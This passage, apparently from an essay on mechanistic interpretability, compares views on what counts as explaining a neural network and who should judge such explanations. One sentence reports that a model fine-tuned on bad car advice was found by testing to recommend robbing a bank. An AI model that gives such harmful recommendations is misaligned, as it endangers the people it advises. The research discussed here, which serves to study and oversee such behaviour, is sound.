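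Lillicrap and Kording's argument also counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because all its atoms are alike and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique and keep the effects of experiences from years ago, and a network's weights likewise preserve what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified description could predict some things well, such as eye movements, but they doubt that one could do everything a brain does in a complicated world.

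But a network can be impossible to summarise as a whole and still have parts that people can explain. A year before *Zoom In*, Lillicrap and Kording proposed a demanding test of such an explanation, which is whether someone could use it to write a working network without training. The handmade curve detectors pass this test for one small part of an image classifier, and the formula for modular addition comes close to passing it for a very small network. Neither result shows that anyone could do the same for everything a language model has learned about balloons.

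The training recipe also leaves out what developers often need to know about a particular model. OpenAI's researchers knew exactly how they had trained their models on bad car advice, including the learning rule, but they had to test the models to find out that one would recommend robbing a bank. The case for Lillicrap and Kording's approach would be much stronger if someone could predict such effects from the training data.

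Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They cite the chip study in a footnote about how much someone could know about a system's parts without understanding the whole. In their view, a network can do well on new examples only if it has learned some of the structure in its data, and researchers can try to extract that structure. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true.

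Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the network's internal activity at each layer as well as its answers, at least for the kind of input under study. This would rule out an account of modular addition that gets every sum right by carrying digits if the network itself doesn't carry digits. But Méloux and colleagues found two different rules that matched the internal activity of their XOR network on every possible input. If there is a single ideal explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe, researchers may have to push a network into states it doesn't normally reach to identify it.

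### Whose understanding counts

These researchers disagree about what an explanation is for and expect different people to judge it. Olah and colleagues want to establish facts that other scientists can check, while Google DeepMind's approach requires a method to work for a developer with a problem. For Lillicrap and Kording, the judge might be an engineer who uses the explanation to build something.

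Leavitt and Morcos add that if a method is supposed to inform people, researchers should test whether it does. In 2017 Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a network that answers questions about pictures. They showed people saliency maps of the picture or question. The highlighted pictures looked informative, but neither kind of map made people any better at predicting the network's answers. A later study with new images found only a weak improvement.

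The same issue arises for people who have to rely on a system without studying it. Kästner and Crook point out that the public often trusts a technology because it believes that someone understands it deeply. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' relevant abilities and limits. Kästner and Crook suggest that society might demand some mechanistic explanation before adopting a system whose effects would be hard to reverse. They also see an advantage in slow research, since it would give political institutions time to respond.

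A developer's sense of understanding the model would be weak support for such a decision. An outside examiner could instead choose new prompts, ask the developer to use the explanation to predict the effects of certain interventions, and then carry out those interventions. This would combine the demand for falsifiable claims with the biologists' willingness to accept partial explanations. If an explanation covered only a quarter of the prompts, the examiner would have to find out whether that quarter included the dangerous ones.
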